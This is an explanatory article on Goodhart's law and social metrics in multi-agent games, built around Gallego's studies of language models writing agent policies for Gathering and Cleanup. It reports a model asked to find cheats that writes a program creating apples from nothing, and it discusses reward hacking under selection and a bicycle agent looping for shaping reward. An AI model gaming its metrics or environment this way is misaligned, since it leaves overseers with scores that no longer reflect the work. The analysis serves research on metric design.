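# Goodhart's law in multi-agent metrics: how agents that can change an environment can manipulate the social metrics computed from it

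## Background: Goodhart's law and games of cooperation

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people use it as a target. The law takes a particular form for social metrics, which score how well a group does together, because the group's members produce the behaviour being scored and can sometimes also change the score by other means.

Suppose that ten agents share an orchard and an observer scores the group by the number of apples it harvests. The observer counts apples mainly because a large harvest is a sign that the agents share the ground sensibly, leave one another in peace and look after the trees. If one agent then gains the power to create ripe apples out of nothing, everyone's harvest goes up. The count is still accurate, because the agents did pick those apples, but it is no longer evidence of cooperation.

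In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked a language model to find ways of cheating in a game about tending an orchard. One of the programs it wrote made apples appear at every step, and the group's social metrics improved along with the cheater's own score.

### What Goodhart and Campbell claimed

Goodhart's law began as a remark about central banks by the British economist Charles Goodhart. The paper it comes from, reprinted as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, looks back on a new approach to monetary management that the British authorities adopted in 1971 and calls the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account that appears to be Goodhart's own, describes the setting. Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so each set a target for the measure of the money supply that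 had, until then, kept the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes and so with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would explain some of the decline, but they would not obviously explain why the breakdown was worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

Goodhart drew the general lesson at a conference in Sydney in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives it as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart had no theory behind this claim. He said in an interview for Radix UK's *Big data* that he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

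The wording most people now quote came two decades later. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, stated Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern then reworded it in a paper on the auditing of British universities, Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Like many others, Gallego gives her sentence under Goodhart's name. But Goodhart's version is a prediction that a relationship between two quantities, such as money and inflation, will fail under pressure, while Strathern's covers only the measure and leaves out what it was supposed to be good for.

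Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, reached a similar idea independently and probably earlier. Under Campbell's law, the more that decisions depend on a quantitative social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. The second claim is stronger because it means that the processes themselves get worse, as well as the measurement.

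Campbell's example of police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, shows how pressure to improve a metric can corrupt both the statistic and the process it is meant to monitor. Officers under pressure to raise the rate could distort the statistic by not recording complaints until they had solved them. The pressure also affected the courts, where a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. In another of Campbell's cases, a school district in Texarkana paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test.

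*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) distinguishes Campbell's observation that participants exploit a metric from Goodhart's that inferences about a system break down when its rules change. The behavioural reading of Goodhart's remark, that people react to being measured, seems to have come later. *Goodhart’s law* supports this reading with the Lucas critique, the argument in economics that a new policy changes people's incentives, so they stop behaving as they did when economists estimated the old relationships. It adds that authorities who have announced a target have reason to overlook manipulation that lets them claim success.

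Even on the narrower reading, Goodhart's law concerned many agents from the start. A monetary aggregate adds up what many banks, firms and households do with their money, so a regularity in it is a regularity in their collective behaviour. Campbell's law adds intent, which matters a good deal for the orchard. Manheim and Garrabrant associate his law with cases in which agents know how the measure will affect a decision and try to corrupt it.

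### Proxy and goal

The same paper defines terms that distinguish these claims. A system can be in various states $s$. A regulator, whoever is trying to steer the system, has a *goal* $G(s)$, a number for how good each state really is. The regulator does not know enough to act on $G$, so it acts on a *proxy* $M(s)$, a number it can compute. In the simplest model, the regulator picks a threshold $c$ and accepts only states with $M(s) \geq c$.

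This works as long as states with a high $M$ tend to have a high $G$. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimising for higher values of the proxy makes that statistical relationship collapse. They distinguish four kinds by cause, only one of which needs a second agent with its own goals.

In the orchard, $M$ is the harvest and $G$ is how well the ten agents cooperate. If apples grow only where agents tend the trees and share the ground, a threshold on the harvest mostly selects groups that do so. A group with an apple-maker will pass the same threshold whether or not its members cooperate. The harvest count is still accurate, but the states that pass now include some that were impossible when the observer chose the proxy.

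### Agents, policies and returns

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions. In the games researchers use to study this, each agent is a marker on a grid, moved by a program. The *state* of the environment is a full description of the game at one moment, covering where each agent stands and which way it faces, which apples can be picked, and which agents are temporarily out of play. At every step, each agent takes one *action* from a fixed list, such as moving left. The rules then turn the old state and all the agents' actions into a new state, and give each agent a *reward*, a number such as +1 for picking an apple.

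One complete play of the game is an *episode*, and in Gallego's version it lasts $H = 1000$ steps. An agent's *return* is the sum of its rewards over the episode. If $r_i^t$ is the reward of agent $i$ at step $t$, then

$$R_i = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_i^t .$$

An agent that picks 120 apples at +1 each, loses 1 fifteen times and receives one penalty of 50 has a return of 120 − 15 − 50 = 55.

A *policy* is the rule that chooses an agent's action from the state. In much of machine learning, the policy is a neural network that training adjusts gradually. A language model writes Gallego's policies as short Python programs. Each program takes the state and the agent's number and returns an action. All ten agents run the same program, which is called self-play. They still behave differently because they stand in different places and the program can treat agent 3 differently from agent 7.

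Game theorists call such a set-up a Markov game, which means that the next state depends only on the present state, the actions taken in it, and possibly chance. Gallego formally defines the games as partially observable, so an agent would normally see only part of the grid. However, he deliberately gave his programs the entire state so that they could plan routes and divide up territory.

A return scores a single agent, while a social metric summarises the whole group's record in one number. Gallego uses four social metrics, which measure the group's total reward per step, how evenly the agents share it, how late in the episode they are still finding apples, and how many agents remain in play. An agent's return also depends on its neighbours, since they may take the apple it was walking towards, but a designer can still use it to see how that agent fared.

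With a social metric this is harder, because one agent can change the number for all ten. The second of the two games below has a penalty beam that subtracts 1 from its user's return and 50 from its target's. One hit lowers the group's total return by 51, the equivalent of 51 apples, not counting any the target might have picked while it was out of play. One agent can also raise the total by looking after the orchard, which increases the harvest of nine others who do nothing to maintain it. Someone who sees only the total cannot tell whether the ten agents earned it together or one did most of the work, or whether that one agent kept to the rules.

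### Gathering and Cleanup

Both games are *sequential social dilemmas*, which are related to the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. A sequential social dilemma has the same conflict, but selfishness is a pattern of behavior over many moves rather than a single choice. According to Gallego, Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced these dilemmas in 2017 with the game Gathering, and Edward Hughes and colleagues extended them in 2018 with Cleanup. The rules and numbers here come from Gallego's versions of the games, each with ten agents.

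In Gathering, agents move on a grid of 38 by 16 cells with around 120 places where apples grow. An agent gets a reward of +1 for each apple it picks, and another apple appears in the same place 25 steps later. Each agent has eight actions: moving in four directions, turning left or right, standing still, and firing a tagging beam straight ahead. Two hits from the beam remove a rival from the game for 25 steps. Firing earns no reward and uses a step the agent could have spent collecting apples.

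The fixed timer limits the harvest. Each place can yield about 40 apples in 1,000 steps, so the whole map can yield roughly 4,800. Fighting cannot raise that total, but it can change who gets the apples. An agent that knocks out its neighbours has their part of the orchard to itself for a while, which makes aggression tempting. If every agent fights, they spend their steps aiming, chasing and sitting out, and apples go unpicked. The dilemma is whether to share the orchard peacefully or try to monopolise it.

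Cleanup is a public goods game, in which individuals give something up for a benefit that everybody shares. The map has a river on one side and an orchard on the other. Waste builds up in the river, and apples grow back only while the river is clean enough. As in Gathering, picking an apple gives a reward of +1. Agents have the same eight actions, plus a cleaning beam that removes the waste in its path. An agent loses 1 each time it fires the cleaning beam. The other beam is much harsher than in Gathering. Its user loses 1, any agent it hits loses 50, and one hit is enough to put the target out of play for 25 steps.

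Suppose that one shot of the cleaning beam produces $b$ extra apples, which the ten agents share equally. After subtracting the penalty of 1 for firing, the group gains $b - 1$, while the agent that fired gains $b/10 - 1$, which is positive only if $b$ is greater than 10. If $b$ is between 1 and 10, the group gains from the shot but the agent that fires it loses. A cleaner probably does even worse than this, because it is at the river while the others are among the trees. A selfish agent will therefore leave the cleaning to others, and if all ten do this, the apples stop growing.

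Gallego's results include a hand-written baseline that shows how much the difference between the games matters. The program always walks to the nearest apple and never fires or cleans. In Gathering, where apples grow back by themselves, ten copies together collected about 1,290 apples per episode, which is tolerable but well short of the maximum. In Cleanup, where apples grow back only if some agents spend time cleaning, ten copies of essentially the same program collected about 100, or ten apples each in 1,000 steps.

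Neither game has an action that creates an apple. A bare patch in Gathering refills only after 25 steps, and an orchard in Cleanup recovers only if some agent gives up reward to clean the river. These rules make the harvest a reasonable proxy. A total near the ceiling in Gathering suggests that the agents spread out and left one another alone, and a large total in Cleanup suggests that some of them cleaned. Both inferences assume that the agents can affect the orchard only through the eight or nine listed actions.

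## How social metrics are computed and what they miss

The four social metrics in Gallego's experiments come from research on over-harvesting. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained groups of simulated agents to collect apples in a "commons game". Apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and once the agents strip a patch, it stays bare until the episode ends. They argue that no single number can adequately track the state of the system when agents' interests conflict, so they define four metrics: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

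*Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis for Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Gallego, 2026) applies the same four formulas to Gathering and Cleanup. Unlike in the commons game, apples in Gathering return on a fixed timer whatever the agents do, and Cleanup has costs and penalties.

### Efficiency

Efficiency is the total of all the agents' returns divided by the length of the episode. With $N$ agents and $H$ steps,

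$$U = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i .$$

In Gathering, apples are the only source of reward, so an efficiency of 3 means the ten agents together picked three apples per step, or 3,000 in an episode.

Perolat and colleagues describe efficiency as an average over players, but their formula divides by the number of steps, and Gallego uses the formula. For a fixed group size and episode length, the two measures differ only by a constant factor. With ten agents and 1,000 steps, the average return is always 100 times the efficiency. When group sizes differ, the two measures can rank groups differently. Over 1,000 steps, four agents with an efficiency of 2.5 earn an average of 625 each, while ten agents with an efficiency of 4.5 earn only 450 each.

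In some of Gallego's experiments, the prompt gives the language model the metrics with a short definition of each. It defines efficiency as the "collective apple collection rate across all agents", which is right for Gathering. In Cleanup, however, the formula also subtracts one point for every shot of either beam and 50 for every agent hit. Efficiency there can therefore be negative, unlike a collection rate, and the first programs that Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for the game averaged −1.01. A group that picks 1,000 apples without firing a shot has the same efficiency as one that picks 2,000 and fires the cleaning beam 1,000 times.

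### Equality

Efficiency is the same however the agents divide the apples. The second metric is meant to register the division:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lvert R_i - R_j \rvert}{2N\sum_i R_i} .$$

The numerator adds up the differences between the returns of every pair of agents, counting each pair twice, and the denominator scales that sum by the group's total return. The fraction is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one member of a large group has everything. It is subtracted from 1 so that a higher score means more equality.

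Take two agents with returns of 20 and 0. The gap of 20, counted twice, gives 40 on top. The bottom is 2 × 2 × 20 = 80, so equality is 1 − 40/80 = 0.5. Other pairs of returns give less sensible results:

| Returns | Total | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 20 | 1 |
| 20 and 0 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 20 and −10 | 10 | −0.5 |
| 20 and −19 | 1 | −18.5 |
| 19 and −20 | −1 | 20.5 |
| 10 and −20 | −10 | 2.5 |
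| −1,000 and −1,000 | −2,000 | 1 |

Equality lies between $1/N$ and 1 (0.1 and 1 for ten agents) as long as no return is negative and at least one is positive. Returns can't be negative in the commons game, because firing the beam carries no penalty and an agent that is hit only misses apples while it is out of play. In Cleanup an agent can finish below zero, which makes the formula unreliable. One agent's loss shrinks the total while widening the gap, so the fraction in the formula can grow without limit. Between the fourth and fifth rows of the table, each agent loses one point, and equality jumps from −18.5 to 20.5 because the total changes sign. If the total is exactly zero, equality is undefined. Returns of 10 and −20 are no more equal than 20 and −10 and leave the group worse off, yet they score 2.5, above the value of 1 for perfect equality.

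These oddities occur in practice. Equality for Claude Sonnet 4.6's first Cleanup programs ranged from −15.9 to 1.00. Under the formula, a score of −15.9 requires a positive but tiny total return, with the average gap between two agents more than thirty times the average return. The same gaps in a group that had harvested well would have produced an unremarkable score. The prompt nevertheless describes a negative value as "highly unequal", and it doesn't explain what a value above 1 would mean.

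The published figures also suggest that Gallego's software does not always apply the formula as printed. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) lists a run of Gathering in which every agent's return was zero. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined, but the listed equality is 1.00, so the software must set the value some other way. The evidence is less clear for negative totals. In the earlier paper's Cleanup results, a Q-learner (a simple program that learns by trial and error how good each action is in each situation) had an efficiency between −0.28 and −0.06 and an equality between −0.37 and 1.00. The formula never gives less than 1 for an episode with a negative total. If the published range covers averages over several episodes, a few episodes with small positive totals could have lowered the average equality. Otherwise, the software handles negative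 totals with a rule that is not in the formula. Under either explanation, an equality score from Cleanup means little when efficiency is near or below zero.

Equality can also mislead when the arithmetic works properly, because it depends on how returns compare with one another and not on how large they are. Ten agents that each lose 1,000 points are as equal as ten that each gain 1,000. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego used GEPA, a method that automatically rewrites a language model's prompt and keeps what works, to look for prompts that would lead Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write Cleanup programs with a good outcome for the worst-off agent. One search instead ended in what Gallego calls an "everyone cleans, nobody eats" regime. Its equality was 1.00, but its efficiency was −2.87, an average loss of 287 points per agent.

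Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model from Google, did even worse. Its first Cleanup programs fired the cleaning beam repeatedly and collected no apples. Efficiency was −10, exactly what ten agents get if each loses one point at every step, and the worst-off agent finished with −1,000. Equality was again 1.00. The explanation in a footnote, that all the agents received "near-zero reward", fits the Gathering run, where returns were zero, but not this run, where they were far below zero.

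### Sustainability

Sustainability is an average of times. If $\bar t_i$ is the mean step at which agent $i$ receives a positive reward, then

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar t_i .$$

Sustainability, measured as mean collection time, should be low when agents strip an orchard early, because they will find nothing to eat later. The metric works well when agents can destroy the resource. In Gallego's results, the hand-written Cleanup program that picks apples and never cleans has a sustainability of 16.4, because the agents ate what was on the trees at the start and almost nothing grew afterwards.

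If every agent in a group collects apples steadily over 1,000 steps, the group's sustainability is about 500. A higher figure means only that the apples were collected later, which isn't necessarily better. If every agent eats a single apple, at the last step, sustainability is 999. The formula averages the agents' mean collection times, so an agent that eats very little counts as much as one that eats a great deal. Suppose there are two agents, and one eats an apple at each of the first 400 steps, leaving only one apple in the orchard, which the other eats at the last step. Their mean times are about 200 and 999, so the group's sustainability is about 600, well above the score for steady harvesting. An agent that never eats has no mean time, and the formula does not specify what value to use for it.

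Apples in Gathering regrow on a fixed timer, so the agents have nothing to conserve, and it is unclear what the sustainability metric measures there. Any program that keeps collecting will score about 500. The Q-learner has both the highest sustainability (508.2) and the lowest efficiency (0.77) in Gallego's Gathering results. It collected apples at an even pace, but gathered only roughly 770 of a possible 4,800 or so in an episode.

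The prompt defines sustainability as "long-term apple availability", but the formula includes only the apples that agents ate. A group that eats a hundred apples in the first hundred steps and then leaves a full orchard alone would have a sustainability of about 50.

### Peace

Peace is the average number of agents in play:

$$P = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \bigl\lvert \{\, i : \text{agent } i \text{ is active at step } t \,\} \bigr\rvert .$$

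Perolat and colleagues calculate peace by subtracting the agent-steps spent in time-out from the total number of agent-steps and dividing by the episode length, which gives the same result. With ten agents, the maximum is 10. Each 25-step removal lowers peace by 0.025, so forty removals lower it from 10 to 9.

The prompt describes peace to the model as the "absence of aggressive beaming" and as a count of agents "not involved in attack beam conflicts", but the formula does not include shots. A group could fire at every step, miss every time, and still score 10. When a shot hits, the target stops counting as active, while the attacker stays in play and counts towards peace.

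The peace score could also rise because agents avoid a threat. In one experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the tagging beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent learned to hold a territory by tagging intruders, and it collected more apples than the others from a smaller part of the map. If the others had learned to keep away, the beam would have removed nobody and the peace score would have been perfect, even though one agent still monopolized the territory.

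Peace can also move in a different direction from the other metrics. Perolat and colleagues tracked all four during training and saw three phases. At first the agents moved at random and collected plenty of apples. Tagging brought them no benefit, so they soon stopped doing it and peace rose. After about 900 episodes, they harvested so well that they depleted the apples. At the low point, the apples ran out about halfway through each episode, and the group collected less than half of what it had when moving at random. From about episode 1,500, agents learned to tag competitors to keep them away from scarce apples, and they gradually began to do so even when apples were plentiful. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above their original levels.

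The paper's explanation is that agents in time-out do not harvest, so fighting lowered the number of agents harvesting at any moment and gave the apples time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned to harvest much less sustainably. The peace curve rules out the possibility that the agents had learned restraint, which someone who saw only the efficiency and sustainability curves might well conclude. This is a good argument for computing more than one metric.

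### The worst-off agent's return

A group in which some agents do badly can still score high on efficiency, and if all of them do equally badly, it can score high on equality. One remedy is to score the group by its lowest return, $\min_i R_i$. This measure is often called maximin because the aim is to maximise the minimum. It draws on the political philosopher John Rawls's principle that a just arrangement makes the worst-off as well off as possible. Gallego uses it as an alternative to efficiency.

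The worst-off agent's return exposes failures that efficiency and equality can hide. In the "everyone cleans" case, the average return was −287, so the worst-off agent cannot have had more than that, whatever the equality score. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote Cleanup programs in a set-up tuned for efficiency, efficiency averaged 3.20 (an average return of 320 per agent), but the worst-off agent typically lost 211 points. In the best of these runs, the program assigned cleaning to the lowest-numbered agents first, so the same agents lost points keeping the river clean every time. Equality averaged 0.55, which suggests somewhat uneven returns but doesn't show that any agent would have done better by standing still for the whole episode.

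Maximin has the opposite weakness, because it ignores everyone except the agent with the fewest points. A group of ten agents with 50 points each scores 50, while a group with nine agents at 500 and one at 49 scores 49, so maximin ranks the much poorer group higher. The score can also vary widely between runs because it depends on a single agent. Gallego reports that the same set-up could score 295 on one set of random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a game, and 100 on another.

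### What goes into the formulas

Together, these measures make up for many of one another's faults. A group that cleans all day and eats nothing has perfect equality but very low efficiency, and a group with one rich agent and nine poor ones has a low equality score. But a problem affects the scores only if it changes at least one of the few quantities in the formulas. Efficiency, equality, sustainability and the worst-off agent's return all depend on the same record of who received what reward at which step, and peace depends on the timers that keep agents out of play.

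The reward record depends on a few parts of the game's state, chiefly where the agents are and which apples the game currently lists as ripe. None of the formulas include the waste in Cleanup's river, which changes the metrics only by affecting whether apples later grow.

None of the formulas accounts for how the environment reached its current state. Consider two episodes of Cleanup. In the first, agents clear the river with the cleaning beam, apples grow, and the agents pick them. In the second, the agents fire the beam just as often but at bare ground, the waste disappears by some means that the rules do not allow, and the same agents pick the same apples. Every reward and timer is the same at every step, so all five measures are the same. If the agents in the second episode stopped firing the beam, their efficiency would be higher than in the first, because they would no longer give up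 reward to clean.

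## How a metric used as feedback becomes a target

Perolat and colleagues used the four metrics to describe what their agents had learned, and the agents learned only from their own rewards. In Gallego's experiments, the metrics can also change the behaviour they describe, because a language model reads them in a prompt and then rewrites the program that all ten agents run. His main experiments ask the model to play well and do not ask it to cheat, so they show what happens to a metric under ordinary optimisation.

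### The synthesis loop

Gallego gives the model two prompts. The system prompt stays the same throughout a game. It contains the rules, a list of the parts of the game's state that a program may read, and ready-made functions for tasks such as finding the shortest path to an apple. It also includes a short working program that walks to the nearest apple and never fires. The user prompt changes from round to round. It always asks for a policy that "maximizes per-agent reward" and mentions that all agents will run the same code, without any talk of cooperation or rivalry. Each round then goes as follows:

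1. The model writes a program, from scratch in the first round and as a revision after that.
2. A checker scans the code for dangerous operations, such as opening files or using the network, and the program plays 50 trial steps to reveal crashes. If it fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, with up to three attempts.
3. Ten copies of the program play a full episode on each of five random seeds.
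4. The software averages the results and puts them into the next user prompt, along with the program's source code.

In symbols,

$$\pi_{k+1} = \mathcal{M}\bigl(p,\; q(\pi_k, \mathcal{F}_k)\bigr),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the program from round $k$, $\mathcal{F}_k$ is the feedback on it, $q$ turns both into a user prompt, $p$ is the system prompt and $\mathcal{M}$ is the language model. The model's weights never change, so whatever it learns from one round to the next has to be in the prompt. The prompt lists the scores of every earlier round, but it includes the code of the latest program only.

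Gallego compares two kinds of feedback. With sparse feedback, the model receives the code and the average return per agent. Dense feedback adds the values of the four social metrics and a short definition of each. The instruction to maximise per-agent reward is the same in both.

### Sparse against dense feedback

Gallego ran the loop in both games with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each run consisted of a first program and three refinements, and he repeated every combination of game, model and feedback three times. The table gives average efficiency, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

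| Game and model | First program | Sparse feedback | Dense feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude | 1.85 (1.52 to 2.02) | 3.47 (3.39 to 3.56) | 3.53 (1.60 to 4.58) |
| Gathering, Gemini | 3.71 (1.90 to 4.46) | 4.58 (4.48 to 4.63) | 4.59 (4.50 to 4.65) |
| Cleanup, Claude | −1.01 (−7.90 to 0.93) | 1.14 (1.04 to 1.32) | 1.37 (1.16 to 1.73) |
| Cleanup, Gemini | 0.45 (−2.32 to 1.28) | 1.79 (1.16 to 2.57) | 2.75 (1.44 to 3.49) |

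Refinement helped a great deal with both sparse and dense feedback. In Cleanup, dense feedback helped more, by 54% for Gemini and 20% for Claude. It also raised sustainability and equality, with equality going from 0.13 to 0.54 for Gemini and from −0.47 to 0.09 for Claude. In Gathering, the two kinds of feedback gave almost the same efficiency. Gemini already collected 4.58 apples per step with sparse feedback, out of a possible 4.8 or so, which left little room for improvement.

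The programs also differed. In one Cleanup program from a sparse run, only four of the ten agents could clean, each starting at its own fixed level of waste. A program from a dense run assigned more cleaners as the river got dirtier, up to seven. In Gathering, a program from a sparse run gave each agent a strip of the map but also had elaborate rules for chasing wounded rivals, while one from a dense run assigned each apple to the agent with the shortest walk and never fired. Gallego took these examples from the best rounds of runs he considered representative, so they don't show how common the difference was.

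The efficiency figures are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Each average covers fifteen episodes, but those episodes come from only three independently written programs. In Cleanup, the ranges for sparse and dense feedback overlap for both models. In Gathering, Claude's worst result with dense feedback (1.60) was below the average of its unrefined first programs.

Gallego's follow-up study from May 2026, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, gives another reason for caution. It used the same dense set-up as a baseline, but Gemini averaged 1.93 in Cleanup, down from 2.75, and Claude averaged 0.86, down from 1.37. Gemini's new average is close to its earlier result with sparse feedback, and Claude's is below its own. The follow-up is not an exact repeat, because the first study set the models' reasoning budget to the maximum and the follow-up lists a fixed one. Still, the same kind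 of feedback gave Gemini results about 0.8 apart, so it is hard to be confident that the 0.96 gap between its sparse and dense results comes from the feedback.

### Feedback aliasing

Gallego explains the advantage in Cleanup with *feedback aliasing*. Two different failures can produce the same average reward, so the reward alone doesn't show what to correct. In Cleanup, a group can lose apples because too few agents clean or because too many do.

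The numbers in the next table are invented. Suppose one program assigns two agents to clean and another assigns six, and the agents average 100 points under each program.

| | Two cleaners | Six cleaners |
|---|---|---|
| Return of each cleaner | 60 | −50 |
| Return of each other agent | 110 | 325 |
| Average return | 100 | 100 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Sustainability | 200 | 500 |

With two cleaners, waste fills the river after a few hundred steps and the apples stop growing, so the agents collect nearly everything early. With six, apples grow throughout the episode, but only four agents are free to pick them full time, and the cleaners finish with a loss. Sparse feedback is 100 in both cases. Dense feedback shows low sustainability with two cleaners, which suggests adding more, and low equality with six, which suggests removing some.

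The model can still learn something from the reward, because it is also given its own code. The code shows that it assigned six cleaners, so it could try four and compare the scores. But it has only three refinements, and it may change several things at once. Dense feedback mainly reduces the number of trials it needs.

Reading the metrics correctly also takes some knowledge of the game. Low equality can mean that one agent is knocking out the others, which calls for a different correction. The metrics' definitions may also help. Gallego tried to keep information about the games out of them, but the definition of sustainability refers to whether "resources are preserved over the episode", and the definition of peace mentions that cleaning waste doesn't lower the score. Dense feedback adds all the numbers and definitions at once, so comparing it with sparse feedback can't show which of them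 helped.

### Information, selection and objective

Gallego concludes that social metrics helped the models coordinate "rather than triggering over-optimization of fairness". How reassuring this is depends on how the loop uses the metrics, which it can do in three ways.

The loop can show the metric to the model as information, which the model may use or ignore. It can also generate several candidates and keep the one that scores highest. This selection favors candidates that score well for any reason, even if the model never sees the metric. Finally, the prompt can state the metric as the objective, in which case the model tries to raise it.

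The original loop returns the program from the last round, even if an earlier one scored higher. But it still has an objective, efficiency, which is one of the social metrics. Efficiency here is the average return divided by 100, so a program that maximises one maximises the other, and efficiency was the target under both sparse and dense feedback. Sparse feedback already includes the average return, so dense feedback only added equality, sustainability and peace, which were given to the model as information.

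Per-agent reward amounts to a measure of the group's welfare, even in a social dilemma, because one program controls all ten agents. The model plans for the whole group and must coordinate ten bodies. As Gallego points out in the follow-up, it doesn't have an individual player's incentive to leave the cleaning to others.

The finding that fairness was not over-optimised comes from a loop in which nobody asked for fairness and nothing selected for it, so it provides little evidence about a loop that makes equality the target. Metrics supplied only as information can also become objectives, because their definitions indicate which direction is better, and a model might take that as an instruction.

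*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses selection methods such as best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and a scoring program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The paper derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect proxy further inevitably lowers true performance, even though nobody has changed the model or asked it to raise the proxy.

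### Redesigning the loop around one metric

The follow-up study does select by a metric. Gallego had a second AI, Claude Opus 4.6 working as a coding agent, redesign the synthesis loop. It could change the prompts, the feedback, the library of ready-made functions, and settings such as the number of refinements, but not the game, the scoring or the code checker.

After each change, the loop produced a new program and the software scored it on random seeds held back for the purpose. If the score beat the best so far by any amount, the change stayed. Otherwise the coding agent restored the old files and tried something else. The score was either efficiency or the return of the worst-off agent. Gallego made two runs for each combination of model and target in Cleanup, and these are the averages:

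| Model and target | Efficiency | Equality | Worst-off agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, original loop | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini, targeting efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini, targeting the worst-off | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude, original loop | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Claude, targeting efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude, targeting the worst-off | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

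With Gemini, targeting efficiency raised the group's total return by about two-thirds, but the worst-off agent did worse than in the original loop. Claude's results moved the same way. This is a Goodhart effect if efficiency is a proxy for how well the members of the group are doing, though someone who cares only about the total would see no failure. The effect needed no tampering, since the agents cleaned the river and picked apples as the rules allow. Gallego inspected the final set-ups and found no attempts to game the evaluation.

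The fall in the worst-off agent's return is less certain than the table suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, Gallego gives that agent's return in the original loop as −99 to −84, which can't be the full range if the average is −159. Possibly the table averages four Gemini baselines, and the quoted range covers only the two that preceded runs targeting the worst-off agent. The other two would then have averaged about −226, and targeting efficiency would have left the worst-off agent roughly where it was. The comparison between the two targets doesn't depend on the baseline. At almost the same efficiency, the worst-off agent's return was −211 when the loop targeted efficiency and 290 when it targeted the worst-off agent.

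The difference comes from which agents clean the river. Gemini's best program for efficiency always sent the same agents first, whereas its best program for the worst-off agent rotated the job. The rotating program used each agent's number and the current step to assign it one of ten roles, three of which were cleaning roles. Agents moved to the next role every 50 steps. An episode has twenty of these shifts, so every agent held each role twice and spent six shifts, or 300 steps, on cleaning duty. Gemini's program for the worst-off agent was about 1% less efficient than its best program for efficiency. For Claude the gap was about 18%, which Gallego attributes to Claude's greater difficulty in writing complicated coordination schemes.

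Monitoring equality would not have revealed the problem, because equality rose from 0.17 to 0.55 when Gemini's loop targeted efficiency. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a typical gap between two agents of about 320 points before and 290 after. Since equality is measured relative to the average return, most of the apparent gain came from the larger harvest rather than a smaller gap.

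The follow-up also shows how easily information turns into an objective. When the target was the worst-off agent's return, the coding agent rewrote Gemini's system prompt to present fairness as the "CRITICAL OBJECTIVE" and include a formula for rotating the cleaners. It also added an alert with an instruction to share the cleaning, which appeared whenever the worst-off agent's return was negative. In one run that targeted efficiency, the feedback instead included an instruction to leave the model's program almost unchanged once efficiency reached 2.5. All four Cleanup runs that targeted the worst-off agent's return ended with an explicit fairness mechanism, and none of the four that targeted efficiency did, although the coding agent's instructions differed only in the name of the metric.

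Keeping every change that scores higher means keeping some that were just lucky. Gallego checked for this by averaging over all the programs that each version of the loop wrote, including those it didn't keep. By this measure, efficiency in Cleanup rose to between 2.5 and 3.0, compared with 3.1 to 3.2 for the kept programs, so luck probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

In Gathering, which this study played with four agents, targeting efficiency raised the worst-off agent's return from 412 to 582 for Gemini and from 0 to 576 for Claude. No agent in Gathering has to give up reward to do a job for the others, so a well-organised harvest benefits everyone. Efficiency can be a good proxy for the worst-off agent's welfare in one game and a poor one in another.

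Targeting efficiency does not always produce the highest efficiency. With the smaller model Gemma 4 26B, the coding agent reached an efficiency of 0.87 in Cleanup when it targeted efficiency, and 1.71 when it targeted how well the worst-off agent did. Gallego suggests that the fairness target pushed the coding agent towards simple rotation schemes, which a weak model could implement and which also increased the harvest. He made only one run for each target, so the difference could be due to chance.

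### Extra signals as rewards

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, has long had trouble with dense signals. If reward comes only at the end of a long task, the agent has little to learn from, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

In a well-known early case, Randløv and Alstrøm (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. By later accounts, an agent that received extra reward for progress towards the goal learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward indefinitely. This works if riding towards the goal earns points and riding away loses none. With one point per metre of progress, for example, an agent that rides ten metres closer to the goal and ten metres back on each lap earns ten points per lap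 without ever reaching the goal.

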